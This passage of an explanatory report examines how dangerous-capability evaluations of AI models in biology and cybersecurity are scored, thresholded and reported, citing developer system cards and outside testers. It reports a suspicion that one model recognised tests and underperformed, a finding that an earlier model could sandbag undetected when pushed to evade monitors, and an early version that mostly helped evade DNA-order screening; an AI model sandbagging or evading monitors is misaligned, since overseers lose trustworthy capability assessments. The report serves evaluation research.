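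Defenders would make long attacks harder to complete unnoticed. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone, the attacker would avoid detection only 19% of the time. Recovering from mistakes would also help less, because each further attempt is another chance to be noticed. A model that finishes a simulated network by trial and error might do much worse against a company that watches its logs, where a slower, quieter model might do better and even overtake it in the ranking.

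These omissions affect rule-out and rule-in differently. If a model fails on an undefended network despite good elicitation and a large budget, it would probably also fail against a defended one without human help. Success on an undefended network is weaker evidence that a model could breach a defended one, though many real organisations also have poor defences. The incidents show that models can get into some real systems, but three or four victims are too few to estimate how often defences would stop them.

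The simulations also leave out people. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that the next phase of AI-powered cybersecurity may depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people direct the models and check their results. If so, testing the model alone could underestimate what a skilled team would achieve with it. Cyber evaluators could measure this gap more easily than biologists can, by running the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend on the same simulated network.

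AISI is building harder ranges with active defences. These should be a better criterion, but as with repeated laboratory trials, some models will have to be tested on both the old and new ranges to keep the results comparable.

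## Reporting a score and deciding on it

Developers usually have to decide about a model before anyone could finish a laboratory trial or build a harder simulated network. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that four companies released between 9 and 18 November 2026. SecureBio tested one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, before release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers got access on 26 October and delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before launch. Evaluators can run a short suite in that time, but someone still has to decide what the score justifies.

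### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds for its models. In 2025, a model needed stronger protections if it reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below it. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons-related text and tighter security around the model's weights.

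In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. It had ruled out that need for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but said it could no longer do so confidently because Opus 4 did better on its tests. It kept the option of removing the protections if later testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

No single score determined Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model covers LAB-Bench, virology questions, questions on bioweapons knowledge, uplift trials and expert red-teaming. Ho and Berg count ten biological evaluations, of which four were automatically scored sets and three were trials or red-teaming. In the trial on acquiring a weapon, Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at a fivefold uplift. Opus 4 reached only 2.5-fold, but Anthropic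 acted anyway.

The threshold of a fivefold uplift was odd in any case. Ho and Berg point out that people without the model scored 25%, so meeting it would require a score of 125%, and Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in activating the protections, because the evidence made the risk plausible, though it did not establish it.

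The policy suited the evidence that short suites can provide. When a rule requires protection unless a developer can show that the capability is absent, a high score can lead to protection without proving that the capability is present. Many false alarms are acceptable under such a rule if each one does little harm. Here a false alarm meant some extra computing and some blocked questions from legitimate users. If it had meant cancelling the model, the same evidence would have been much harder to act on.

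### OpenAI's "High" ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of concern, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the first precautionary use of this rating. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition, but applied the safeguards anyway. OpenAI then did the same for its GPT-5 reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records that by July 2026 even the smallest of three new models received the rating.

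In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound on capability, since better prompting or longer runs might reveal more. Its 95% intervals come from resampling the model's attempts at each problem, so they mostly leave out variation from the choice of problems and can be much too narrow on a short test. OpenAI also warns that a model with web access may look up an answer instead of working it out, and where this matters, OpenAI plots only results without browsing.

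The clearest example of a short suite with a numerical threshold came in October 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-6, a biological research model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports the results on a test of biorisk knowledge, for which OpenAI uses an indicative High threshold of 80%.

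| Model | Questions refused | Score with refusals counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% |

Both models would fall below the threshold on these scores, one by less than 2 points and the other by nearly 17, although their underlying knowledge is presumably the same. OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, and on that score GPT-Rosalind-6 was above the threshold at 85.0%.

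Comparing the two models also gives a rare indication of how many refused questions a model could have answered correctly. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 19.8 percentage points fewer of the questions and got 15 points more of them right, so it apparently answered about three quarters of the extra questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra was right on about 89% of the questions it answered, so the refused questions were probably somewhat harder, and leaving them out would slightly overstate the model's knowledge. This estimate is rough. The scores use the most frequent of 32 answers, and the published figures don't add up exactly (78.3 and 9.4 make 87.7, not 85.0), so OpenAI may have counted refusals and correct answers in different ways.

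GPT-Rosalind-6 passed three of four thresholds when refusals were counted as correct, and OpenAI kept the High rating. The four tests are presumably those listed first in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026): the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, the biorisk knowledge test and a virology troubleshooting test in which the model selects all the correct statements. WMDP is not on the list. A developer who combines several tests should also state how many passes decide the result. If the tests are used to rule out a capability, one pass should prevent clearance, since each test may detect knowledge that the others miss.

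### The system cards of late 2026

By late 2026, leading developers assumed that their strongest models could help a novice and were asking whether the models had reached the next threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate sections for the biological tests that bear on the High threshold, those that bear on Critical, and those included for information. This is good practice because it ties each test to a claim. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity.

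Anthropic makes a similar distinction. A model at its CB-1 level could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, while a model at CB-2 could functionally replace rare expert talent. In September 2026, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Questions that test whether a model could help a beginner are poorly suited to judging whether it has reached CB-2, because a model might answer all of them correctly and still be unable to design anything new.

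Developers have begun to add tests of research ability. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one called Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so contamination is very unlikely. But 21 results are too few to distinguish similar models, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory.

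Outside evaluators disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's own High-level tests showed a slight decline, and its Critical-level tests showed slight progress. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and underperformed, but differences between the tests, or chance, could also explain the mixed results.

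However, his suspicion is hard to dismiss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the earlier model could underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. The model did this under instruction, so the result doesn't show that it does so habitually. But a developer who wants to conclude that such a model is below Critical in biology can't rule out underperformance by reading its written reasoning.

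Anthropic has also used scores to compare a new model with one it has already assessed. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold for automating AI research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Requiring a lower result on every test is safer than comparing totals. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and gave Opus 5 ASL-3 protections. Such comparisons are only as reliable as the assessment of the reference model, and Anthropic had found it much less clear that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 than that earlier models were.

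According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's policy since February 2026 has put less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out decisions and more on an overall assessment of risk. The summary also reports that the model saturated many of the concrete tests, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgement calls.

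In cybersecurity, developers have more direct evidence. OpenAI's Critical level is for models that can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. Such findings would support a Critical rating much better than any quiz score could.

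### What saturation does to a cut-off

A cut-off can stop distinguishing between leading models long before a suite is saturated. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT, well below saturation but far above the expert baseline of 21.6%. An evaluator who used that baseline as the cut-off would flag every leading model. In July 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* described a model that outscored every human expert on all four of its knowledge tests.

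Anthropic's 2025 system card called VCT saturated because models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg object that the best score was only 43.8%. They are right that the test could still rank models, but it was no longer useful to an evaluator who hoped to clear a model by showing that it scored below the experts.

Once a suite flags every model in a group, its specificity for that group is 0, and a flag doesn't change the odds that a model is hazardous. Evaluators can no longer use the suite to rule out hazardous capabilities because no model scores low, and a high score was never enough to establish that a model has them.

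Raising the cut-off to 70% would classify GPT-6.2 Astra as safe on VCT. But no one has shown that a model that scores 61% can't help a novice, so the only basis for the new cut-off would be a wish to clear the model. Harder questions would restore the test's ability to rank models, but they wouldn't show which scores are safe unless evaluators also checked the new scores against a criterion.

### Where a low score is still useful

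Some small models still score low, and a model that stays near chance after serious elicitation probably lacks the knowledge to help someone cause harm. This result matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them after release.

A low score is also informative about a model trained on filtered data if the score stays low when the model is given relevant documents, and about a model that has undergone unlearning if further training doesn't raise the score. For any other model, a cheap suite can serve as a first screen to decide which models get expensive tests, so a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary expensive test.

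Another advantage of public suites is that outsiders can run them. Ho and Berg looked at eight developers in June 2025 and found that four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they had tested for biological risk. Even among the other four, it was rarely known how one developer's model performed on another's private test. A weak test that anyone can run on every model will sometimes be more useful than a better one that only its owner can run.

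### What official texts ask for

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, asks for evaluations with high internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, such as a cue in the answer options. External validity means the result holds outside the test. For a hazard suite, this requires predicting a criterion, which is an unsolved problem. The Code also asks developers to elicit capabilities well enough to avoid underestimating them.

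In the United States, the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the draft guidance on misuse risk, which is voluntary. The guidance recommends starting with tests that need few resources, which amounts to using short suites as a screen. It also recommends that developers be transparent about misuse risk.

Neither text specifies a minimum sensitivity or a maximum share of false alarms. This is understandable, since nobody has measured these rates for a hazard suite. As a result, a developer can report a WMDP score in good faith without giving evidence about how often such a score misleads.

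### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Developers keep parts of their tests secret to avoid helping attackers and to prevent contamination. Ho and Berg accept the first reason but doubt that it explains every omission. The range of possible scores in a trial, the elicitation methods and the red team's expertise are not dangerous to reveal. Without these details, readers have to take the conclusions on trust, even though developers may have an incentive to test too little or understate the risk to avoid the burden of safeguards.

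Outside testing has caught important problems. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra for help evading the screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Infobae reports that in the autumn OpenAI also corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology, which SecureBio had obtained, from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the model could search the web and the comparison models could not. The error was small, but finding it required a record of the settings.

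These cases suggest that an independent evaluator can see the questions, test model versions that lack safeguards, and then publish the methods, counts and error rates. SecureBio kept control of its own methods and compared its work with AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments, but it depended on OpenAI for access and had less than three weeks. Developers who fear leaks could give the scores for individual steps only to a government institute, because an attacker might learn from those scores where a model is most useful.

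A published result also needs a test date. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which tracks refusals on 542 prompts, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology questions rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A reader comparing two models tested a month apart might mistake such a change for a difference between the models.

### A worked report

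Suppose evaluators have to report on Model X, a small open-weight model whose developer filtered virology out of its training data. All the figures are invented, and the error rates come from the earlier 40-model example.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model X would not double novices' success rate in a harmless virology trial |
| Test conditions | Weights as released, tested 2 to 6 November, no tools, all prompts and settings listed |
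| Suite | 400 four-choice questions, 80 on each of five steps |
| Population | 40 models, of which 10 doubled the success rate and 3 had filtered training data |
| Criterion | The trial, judged by staff who did not know the scores |
| Cut-off | 60%, fixed before testing |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.98) |
| Specificity | 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.75) |
| Score | 46% (95% interval 41% to 51%), with 12 refusals counted as wrong |

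The evaluators could publish all of this without revealing any test questions. They would then list every check on the score, including those that made no difference.

| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as correct | 49% | Refusals do not explain the low score |
| Show the options without the questions | 30% | Cues in the options help only slightly |
| Use 200 unpublished questions | 45% | No sign of contamination |
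| Compare with ordinary models of equal general ability | They average 63%, with a standard deviation of 5 points | The weakness is specific to the subject, as filtering would cause |
| Remove the safeguards | 47% | Refusal training hides little |
| Train on 10 correct answers and score the other 390 | 49% | No sign of underperformance that simple training would undo |
| Supply relevant papers | 71% | The model passes the cut-off |

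Without the last check, the evaluators might have cleared the model. A score below the cut-off would leave about a 5% chance that the model was hazardous, or 18% if the suite's true sensitivity were at the bottom of its interval. Both figures assume that the suite works as well on filtered models as on others, but only three of the 40 models were filtered.

The result with papers means that the evaluators can't clear Model X for release, because anyone who downloads the weights can connect the model to a search tool or paste in a document. They can still report that it recalls little virology. They haven't shown that it is dangerous either, because a novice with the same papers might do equally well without the model. The next test should therefore give the papers to two groups of novices and Model X to only one of them.
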